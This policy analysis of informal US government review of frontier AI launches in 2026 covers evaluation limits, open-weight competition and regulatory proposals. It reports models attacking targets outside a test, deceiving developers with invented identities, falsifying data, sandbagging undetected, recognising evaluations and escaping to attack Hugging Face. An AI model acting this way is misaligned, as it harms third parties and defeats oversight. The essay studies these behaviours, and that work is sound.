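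The arrangement looks much like the GPT-5.6 preview, which OpenAI had limited at the government's request. OpenAI may have decided on its own that giving defenders a head start was sensible. But it had also learned in June what officials were likely to ask for, so it could have complied before they asked. Informal approval of that kind would leave almost no trace, and outsiders could not distinguish it from ordinary caution.

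UK AISI tested Astra before the launch. It simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Other AI models simulated the internet and everyone on it, so nobody was harmed. OpenAI published these findings but did not link them to any change in the launch, and it did not say how long the British test lasted. CAISI's role in the launch is unclear.

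### Britain loses access and regains it

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 two days before Astra. According to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the company declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI but gave similar American organisations access. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

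White House officials asked both OpenAI and Anthropic that month to withhold models from British testers, which may explain the decision. If so, officials used a request to prevent a safety test, and the model still went on sale. It is harder to explain why UK AISI could test Astra at about the same time, though OpenAI may already have given it access before officials made the request.

The public could use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to people and organisations it had vetted. Mythos 5.1's abilities also powered Claude Security, a product available to every business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, so more organisations benefited from the model than had direct access to it.

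UK AISI had regained access by November 9, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The institute later published a finding about a pre-release version, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on the institute's tests in Anthropic's safety report. The two products are again one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's own verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). CNBC's sources predicted in July that officials would have a say over the applicants, but it is unclear whether they do.

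Google's launches are the hardest to assess. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, when only selected users had access. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. Google had an agreement with CAISI, so CAISI may well have tested one or both models, but it is unclear whether it did. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, an average of about 16 days between launches. If officials had spent 30 days reviewing each model, they would have been reviewing at least two at once for much of the autumn.

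| Launch | Government testing | Main finding | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 1 | American organisations reportedly had access, UK AISI did not | Unclear | Anthropic vetted Mythos users; officials sought to keep models from British testers |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | UK AISI, for an unknown period | Attacks on targets outside a simulated exercise | OpenAI delayed and staged the launch |
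| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 28, and Neon, November 18 | Unclear | Unclear | Only selected users had Carbon at first, for unclear reasons |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 9 | UK AISI, for an unknown period | Mythos often considered that it might be in a test | Anthropic required an application for Mythos |

### What testers can learn in 30 days

A month is long enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, because one success proves it. Astra's attack on the browser took less than two days of running time. If the NSA's testers had Astra for a week, they could probably confirm that its hacking ability exceeded any sensible threshold.

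Failures are much harder to interpret. Irregular, which had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol. In those tests, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges and never successfully attacked a fully hardened target. But OpenAI's staff saw it break into a hardened browser and operating system. The two groups may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI also gave Astra web access and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, which a tester with less time or money might not do. Officials who relied on Irregular's tests alone could have underestimated the model.

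Tests also become outdated quickly. OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests because they had become too easy to distinguish between models. Astra scored 100% on a replacement, ExploitBench, even when set to reason as little as possible. Its training data may have helped. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw that testers had given it, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The NSA's benchmark is classified, which gives it some protection against models having seen the answers in training, but the agency will still need harder tasks every few months if the threshold is to separate one generation of models from the next.

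Testers have the most trouble with rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had a near-final version of Astra for three days. In one exercise, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had done only 500 runs, it would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no falsification. A rate that low would still matter in a product that handles millions of tasks. Astra's output also included suspicions that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in such a short test were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

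### Why a suspicious model weakens a good result

UK AISI found an even higher rate when it tested Mythos 5.2 before launch. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which the institute published on December 2, reports that in 96% of cases the pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Suppose testers run 500 trials of such a model and see no bad behaviour. If the model treated every trial as real work, they could be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.6% of similar situations. But a model might behave well only because it identifies the trial as a likely test. If it does so in 96% of the trials, only 20 show how it behaves otherwise. Those 20 clean trials are compatible with misbehaviour in up to 14% of real cases. Running more trials of the same kind helps only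 slowly, because the model would identify nearly all of them as likely tests too.

This is the worst case, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behavior. OpenAI tried to check this by having Astra continue more than 54,000 past coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them. OpenAI then excluded every task in which Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had voiced such a suspicion. On the rest, Astra still committed about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol, so suspicion does not seem to explain the whole improvement.

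That check depends on the model writing down its suspicions, which is becoming less reliable. OpenAI measured how often its models could follow instructions about the form of their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra succeeded 61% of the time and Sol 16%. Astra could also deliberately do badly on a test without alerting a monitor designed to catch this, but only when testers told it to. So far, these results are mainly a reason for caution about tests of behaviour. If a model ever did badly on purpose without being told to, officials could no longer trust a low score for hacking ability either.

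These doubts do much less to undermine a bad result. In July, during one of UK AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that nothing is real.

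Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested in this way. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Improved training may have made the models safer, or they may have become better at recognising a test. Two organisations with months of access have not settled the question, so officials are unlikely to do so in 30 days. Officials can reasonably delay a launch over a bad result, but they have much weaker grounds for telling a developer to go ahead because of a good one.

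### Dangers below the threshold

The June order defines a covered frontier model by its hacking ability alone, so a review under the order need not examine anything else, including Astra's abilities in biology. Astra scored 56% on questions about fixing problems in virus experiments, while OpenAI puts a strong human expert's score at about 31%. Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of four such biology tests, and the company kept its strict biological safeguards as a precaution.

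Anthropic ran a different kind of biology test on Mythos 5.2. Teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for teams using an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. No team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not belong in Anthropic's next risk category. But he doubted that this kind of test would give warning before a model reached that category, since each new model is only modestly better than the last.

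For now, the narrow threshold probably excludes few dangerous models from review, because the models that lead in biology also lead in hacking. The greater risk is that officials will review a model but examine only its hacking skills. CAISI could still test for biological dangers under its own agreements with developers, as it did in 2024, but outsiders can't tell how far this makes up for a review limited to hacking.

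### Models that are never released

The 30-day review ends when a developer gives a model to its trusted partners. If the developer never does that, the review never has to begin. Under the June order, a company can involve officials early by asking whether a model still in development is covered, but it has little reason to ask about a model it does not intend to sell.

Unreleased frontier models may soon be common. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were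 also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Employees' fears are weaker evidence than test results, and neither company has published any for the models in question.

An internal model can do harm in at least two ways. It can escape, as OpenAI's models did in July when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It can also speed up the development of its successors. Mowshowitz cites a November estimate by METR that AI was making research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times as fast. A company with a strong internal model could therefore move further ahead of what officials have seen without launching anything.

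After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its own rules. It encrypted stored copies of Astra and required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. It limited internal use at first and monitored every task in which the model could use tools, with staff on call to stop it. OpenAI also paused work that did not meet these standards. These substantial precautions covered the period before launch, which a launch review misses. But OpenAI wrote the rules and judged its own compliance, and competitors do not have to adopt similar ones.

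### Two companies report weaknesses in encryption

The period's most significant known case of cooperation with the government also involved unreleased models. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in the preceding months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software update can't repair them, and users have to move to different methods. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

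This was close to the "blockbuster" that the NSA had feared in the early 1980s. In 2026 two rival companies each had such a result, and neither published it, though either result would have made them famous. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. They also did not name any affected algorithm. Both moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods based on different mathematics, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

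Officials handled their side less smoothly. On December 2, the NSA warned in its own notice of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, it joined two other federal bodies in stating that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before officials and the companies coordinated their messages. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so the public cannot check how promptly they reported the flaws or how long the government waited to issue a warning.

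Still, the episode is good evidence that a government and two developers can keep a dangerous discovery private while they prepare a response. It is much weaker evidence that developers will give officials a say over launches. The companies gave up some scientific credit by staying silent about a mathematical method, but they would lose revenue and customers by holding back a finished model. Their interests also matched the government's, because their own systems relied on the cryptography at risk. Anthropic's interests did not match the government's in June, when it declined to withdraw Fable 5.

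The secrecy also depends on nobody else making the same discovery. Two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, and they said in their statement that American developers are not the only ones doing this research. A third developer with a similar model could publish the methods, or quietly use them, without speaking to an American official.

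## What happens as more developers reach the frontier

The value of delaying a launch, like that of keeping the cryptographic weaknesses secret, depends on what other developers do. A delay protects the public until a developer that has not agreed to wait releases an equally capable model. After that, it mostly hurts the company that waited. As more developers reach the frontier, each risks losing more customers by waiting, and each delay protects the public for less time.

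### Bargains under the threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, analysed a similar bargain, in which a regulator offers a polluting firm an agreement while the legislature may be about to pass a law. They assumed that the law would give the firm less freedom in how to cut pollution, so the same cut would cost more. They found that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides. How much the firm concedes depends on how likely the law is. Roughly, a firm that sees a 50% chance of a law costing it $100 million will accept any agreement that costs it less than $50 million.

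This fits June 2026 fairly well, because officials dealt with OpenAI alone and the possible penalty was an export directive. With several firms, each may hope the others will bear the cost, which economists call free-riding. Segerson and Miceli found in an earlier version of the paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), that free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

Dawson and Segerson examined that problem in detail in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2008). They assumed an industry of identical firms with a limit on its total emissions. If the industry exceeds the limit, every firm pays a tax high enough to bring emissions down to the limit. Firms that join the voluntary agreement share the necessary cuts equally, and the rest make no cuts.

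Their 2003 working paper gives an example with two firms. Without regulation, each emits 10 units and earns $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions to 16 units and threatens a tax of $4 per unit. The table shows what each firm would earn, with Firm 1 listed first.

| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

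If Firm 2 takes part, Firm 1 earns $4 more by staying out. Firm 2 must then make the whole cut itself, but it still prefers $84 to the $64 under the tax. So exactly one firm takes part, and it meets the target. With more firms, participation settles at the smallest group that can meet the target and earn at least as much as under the tax. No firm in that group leaves, because the agreement would collapse and it would pay the tax too. But if no firm would gain by meeting the target alone, the industry can also get stuck with no firms taking part.

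The share of firms that free-ride does not necessarily rise as an industry grows. In a 2000 version of the paper, Dawson and Segerson showed that the share of firms taking part stays the same if the regulator raises the emissions limit in proportion to the number of firms. The theory therefore does not support the simple claim that voluntary agreements fail in large groups.

Frontier AI differs from their model in several ways, not all of them bad for officials. A polluter can cut its emissions further to make up for a neighbour that does nothing, but a developer that waits eight weeks cannot make up for one that doesn't wait at all. This could help officials, because if one early launch would lead to a harsh law for everyone, no developer could safely free-ride, and all of them might wait. But the threat works only on companies that the law would hurt. A Chinese developer would probably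 gain customers if Congress required its American competitors to get licences.

Dawson and Segerson also assumed that one firm's decision to take part hardly affects another's sales. That is reasonable when pollution control is a small part of a firm's costs, but for an AI developer, lost sales are the main cost of waiting. On the other hand, they left out penalties aimed at a single firm, and the Commerce directive was one. An American developer that refuses a request can't count on sharing the punishment with its competitors.

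*A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) examines negotiations between regulators and several firms, and finds that the firm with the "most aggressive attitude" towards controls essentially determines the outcome. If the same holds for AI, officials would struggle to get the whole industry to agree to a longer delay than its most stubborn developer would accept.

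### A simple model of the decision to wait

The effect of competition is easier to see in a small model. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A developer waits if

w(d + sk) ≤ qP

where:

- w is the length of the delay in weeks
- d is what each week of delay costs the developer even if all its rivals wait
- s is what it loses each week to each rival that does not wait
- k is the number of those rivals
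- q is the chance that officials punish a refusal
- P is the cost of the punishment

Suppose that w = 4, d = 1, s = 2 and qP = 20, with costs in any unit of money.

| Rivals that do not wait (k) | Cost of waiting | Expected punishment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | Waits |
| 1 | 12 | 20 | Waits |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | Indifferent |
| 3 | 28 | 20 | Refuses |

Only rivals that refuse to wait count towards k. Fifteen developers could all wait indefinitely, because each would lose 4 by waiting but face an expected punishment of 20 for launching. But once there are at least four developers, a general refusal can also sustain itself, because each developer sees at least three others launching. With three developers it can't, because each has only two rivals. Compliance is therefore more fragile in a larger group, even if its members start out just as willing to wait.

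Companies that officials can't influence weaken informal approval the most. If three such companies had equally good models, every company that officials can influence would refuse to wait for approval, including those that would have preferred to wait if the others did too.

Officials can respond by asking for a shorter delay. If they halve it to two weeks, the developer will still comply when up to four rivals refuse. Doubling the expected punishment would have the same effect. OpenAI's thirteen-day wait in June and July was therefore much easier to accept than a full 30-day review followed by a period for trusted partners. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) reviews research, some of which argues that voluntary schemes work best with a strong threat behind them. This also holds in the model, though a shorter delay burdens everyone less.

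The model probably overstates the effect of the tenth rival, because customers that have already left can't be lost again. It also leaves out the benefits of a review, such as greater trust from customers. But it is too optimistic in treating q as fixed. Officials took one company's models off the market in June, but would find it much harder to do the same to ten companies at once. If developers know this, each company that refuses makes it safer for the next to refuse.

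### The odds of full compliance and the queue for reviews

If each developer independently complied with a government request 95% of the time, three developers would all comply in 86% of cases, but twenty would all comply in only 36%. For all twenty to comply as often as all three, each would have to comply more than 99% of the time.

Developers watch one another, so their choices are not independent. This should make it more likely that all of them comply, but it also means that if one refuses, others are more likely to refuse too.

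More reviews would also run at the same time. If each developer launches six models a year and each review lasts 30 days, an average of about 1.5 reviews would be running at once with three developers, and about 7.4 with fifteen. Launches don't arrive evenly, and if the fifteen developers launched at random, ten or more reviews would be running at once about a fifth of the time. The Bank of England could take on more firms in the 1970s because it hired more supervisors. Reviewers for AI models would be harder to find, because few people can judge whether a model's attack on a browser is new, and developers want to hire them too. Trusted partners would face a similar problem. With fifteen developers, a power company with access to every model would receive a new one about every four days.

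These figures apply if every launch needs a review. Officials could keep the queue short by examining only models that can do something new, which is how the June order is supposed to work. The length of the queue would then depend on how many developers produce such models.

### Counting the developers near the frontier

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, gave the top three places to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three companies are American and keep these models' weights private. By that ranking, the frontier has about as few developers as it did when officials made their first requests.

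A slightly looser count of frontier developers is much larger. In October the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' main index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It scored 55 to Astra's 53 and placed fourth overall (송, 2026, *키미 K3.1 프로*). Moonshot published the weights on November 4, only two months after OpenAI launched Astra.

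Franzen also lists models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta among those that Kimi overtook. Adding Z.ai, another Chinese developer, and Amazon, which released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, brings the total to about nine companies at or fairly near the frontier, five American and four Chinese. It is unclear whether the French company Mistral belongs on the list. It released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, but size alone is a poor guide to a model's ability.

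Developers behind the frontier are competing fiercely. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) noted in April that Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek had released the three leading open-weight models in one week. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on September 1, closed models held the top four places on Artificial Analysis' index and open-weight models held the next four. Mozilla favours open AI, but Artificial Analysis produced the rankings.

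### How far behind the open-weight models are

Several researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in time, the most useful unit for judging a delay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the release of the first public closed model with a given score or better to the release of each open-weight model with that score. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which the company's *AI Trends* describes as an estimate based on item response theory. This statistical method, also used for school exams, makes it possible to compare candidates who answered different questions.

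Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a similar index. Others have measured hacking ability, which matters more for the June order. The table gives the main results.

| What was measured | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| General ability, Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
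| General ability, Epoch AI | Average of the best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Z.ai developed both GLM models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. The equivalent gap in 2025 was 6 to 10 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result for hacking and put the model about six months behind in general ability. CAISI published it on July 8, so the reported instruction in June to stop publishing evaluations evidently did not cover every model.

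These results help settle a dispute from June, when critics of the limits on GPT-5.6 argued that Chinese developers had already caught up in hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. The two government institutes tested a wider range of skills, and both found a gap of several months. The critics were probably right about some common security tasks but wrong about hacking as a whole.

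The true gap may be longer than the general indexes indicate. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 tests and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train a model on material that resembles a public test, which raises its score more than its ability. Raschka pointed out that the leading companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

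The gap shows no steady trend either, as followers repeatedly come close and then the leaders launch something new. In July, analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought Moonshot's Kimi K3 could narrow it to "weeks". By Raschka's measure, that model was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found the average gap had widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. After the American launches in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis' main index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

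All the hacking results above predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is also uncertain how soon an open-weight model will match Claude Mythos Preview, the model that started the American reviews. UK AISI warned that the gap it measured does not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### How much a delay buys

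Suppose an open-weight model will match a new American model in hacking six months after the American developer finishes it. If the developer gives trusted partners immediate access but delays the public launch by a month, those partners have six months to prepare and everyone else has five. The delay keeps criminals away from the American model for a month, but it also shortens the time a hospital or small software company outside the programme has to find its own weaknesses with that model.

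This assumes that followers work independently, which some may not. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have built GLM-5.2 partly by distillation, training it on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the claim. If followers rely on distillation, delaying an American launch also delays the copy, so a request to wait protects the public for longer than it would if followers worked independently.

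Falling prices add to the danger once an open-weight model has caught up. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score with AI models was falling about 13-fold a year. An attempt at The Last Ones with Mythos Preview cost up to $12,500 in April. If hacking costs fell at the same rate, an equally successful attempt would cost about $960 a year later. Chinese models are already cheap to run. UK AISI put the cost of one long attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

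Epoch AI's estimate covers the price of using AI, not of training it. It means that an ability only rich attackers can afford at launch soon becomes affordable to many others, but not that 13 times as many companies can build a frontier model each year.

### Why requests hardly affect these developers

American officials have little leverage over a Chinese developer. It has no federal contracts to lose, and the NSA will not share classified findings with it. Congress can keep its products out of some American markets, but cannot require it to get a licence before it publishes a model in China. An "is informed" letter like the one Anthropic received controls exports from the United States, and Moonshot's weights are not exported from there. Chinese officials can make their own requests, but they may care about different dangers.

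Mistral is in an allied country, so American officials could at least ask the French government for help. They can easily approach Amazon directly, because it sells cloud services to federal agencies and its chief executive was talking to cabinet members in June. But the August framework exempts open-weight models, as Dahlkamp and colleagues reported, so officials don't need to ask Amazon to submit the next version of Ergo. Nolan observed that the exemption also leaves out the releases that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Including them would have changed little, because the framework is voluntary.

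Most of the powers that officials used in 2026, such as having a customer cut off or a model withdrawn, also depend on a company that runs the model, so they don't work against downloaded weights. Refusals built into the model are little help either. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in UK AISI's tests, but the testers got around this by trying again.

An outsider may still delay a release for its own reasons. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 until it had finished safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. No American official is known to have asked it to. A company that wants foreign businesses to trust its models has some reason to be careful, as the seed companies did when they consulted the FDA. But Z.ai itself decided how long to wait and what to fix, and nobody in Washington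 could base plans on its decision.

### Chips and cloud services as points of control

Informal approval could still last, because frontier models need enormous numbers of advanced chips and only a few companies can buy or rent that many. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. If the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising, the number of leading developers may stay at three or four, however many others follow them.

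Moonshot's experience supports this. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. A competitor that can't serve more customers can't take many from a developer that is waiting. In the simple model, this means a smaller s. If s were 0.5 instead of 2, the developer would become indifferent at eight rivals instead of two. But Krywko also explains that Moonshot can get around the shortage by publishing the weights, which lets other companies run the model on their own chips and sell access to it.

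The evidence on training is less favorable to the American leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. By these estimates, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with about a tenth of the computation. Epoch AI also estimates that xAI used about 7.6 times as many operations for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored 147.

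A large supply of chips does not guarantee a lead, and a developer can follow the leaders with far fewer. It is less clear whether a developer could take the lead with so few. A follower knows which methods worked for others and may be able to copy answers from their models, while a leader has to use chips on experiments that fail.

The US government can influence the supply of chips much more directly than the release of a foreign model. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that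 access entirely. A company has reason to exaggerate the harm from a rule it dislikes, but if the forecast is right, the rule could do more than private calls to give American developers time to delay their releases. It would not slow Amazon, Meta or Mistral.

Cloud companies could also help control how a model is used after its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has. A small criminal group would probably have to rent a server, and the cloud company could check the group's identity or watch for signs of an attack. A state or a large criminal organisation could buy its own server.

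This barrier is temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Cloud companies could therefore help slow the spread of a dangerous ability for perhaps a year, if they were willing to monitor their customers that closely.

### Whether a few months is enough to repair software

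Defenders only need to keep a model away from attackers until they have fixed the flaws it can find. UK AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time", and measured it at 4 to 7 months for organisations with access to the best closed models. A well-staffed software company can repair many serious flaws in that time, particularly if it uses the same model to write the repairs.

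Even after developers find and fix a flaw, users are not protected until they install the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an experiment with Firefox, a web browser whose developers make code changes public before the finished update reaches users. GLM-5.3, the model that Z.ai had held back for safety work, used the published security fixes to build working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim.

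The experiment weakens the case for relying on a head start. A repair reveals where the flaw was, so an attacker with an older model can skip the hardest step, finding it. More early access for defenders would produce more repairs, and attackers could use each published repair as a guide until users install it. Software companies can reduce the danger by keeping fixes private until an update is ready and then sending it out quickly. Firefox can update millions of browsers automatically, but a hospital with old equipment may need months to test an update, or may never receive one.

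Critics of open release stress this imbalance. One quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* pointed out that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Defenders of open weights can point to Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's escaped models were attacking it in July. Hugging Face could run the model without waiting for a developer or a government to approve the company as a trusted partner.

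### Evidence that would decide the question

The two views lead to different predictions about the next year. If followers keep their pace, an open-weight model should soon complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test that Mythos Preview first completed in April 2026. In UK AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If an open-weight model finished all 32 steps by early 2027, a request to delay an American launch would be useful for well under a year. If none had by the end of 2027, the need for chips and money would look like a lasting barrier, and officials could keep focusing on a few companies.

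Moonshot's release dates will test the chip rule. A longer interval would support the forecast in the Business Times, especially if Chinese developers with their own supply of chips did not slow down at the same time.

Even a short lead over open-weight models is long enough if most important systems are made safe before it ends. Companies hold most of the figures needed to judge this. If software companies reported how many of the flaws found by Anthropic's partners they had fixed, and what share of users had installed the fixes after three and six months, governments could compare the pace of repairs with the length of the lead.

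The most direct evidence would come from a request for a month's delay when two or three equally capable models were already on sale. OpenAI agreed to wait in June, but its closest competitor's best public model was offline then, so k was unusually low. If a developer still waited under the harder conditions, competition would matter less than the simple model assumes. If it refused, how much business it had expected to lose by waiting would help show how many rivals there can be before informal approval stops working.

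## Proposals to replace requests with written law

A developer is less willing to delay a release when its rivals are launching. Congress could remove the concern about American rivals by imposing the same duty on all American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal rules in June 2026, according to Lawfare. All three accepted some outside check on their most capable models, but they disagreed about whether anyone should be able to stop a launch.

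### What the companies asked for

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would make developers test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would examine the models and publish its own view. If the tests revealed a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could fine the developer, bar it from launching more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on sale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the June order should have made testing compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

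In a plan published on June 10, two days before the Commerce directive, Anthropic presented the blocking power as a set of options and listed several ways to limit it. The agency might have to win in court before it could impose a penalty. It might be allowed to act only on specific violations, such as a skipped evaluation or a bad result, and not on its own assessment of the risk. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. With all these limits in force, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could not have restricted Fable 5 based on officials' own interpretation of a jailbreak.

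OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a launch. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could launch without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks to give companies one national standard.

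In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) called the missed-deadline rule the crux of the plan. The rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded, so Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Khan also questioned OpenAI's plan to build a network of private assessors. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

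Google wants a new Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO, which industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. FARO would set national standards and check that developers met them before releasing their most advanced models in the United States, according to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, discussed the plan on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, which compared FARO to FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms (Frazier and Walker, 2026).

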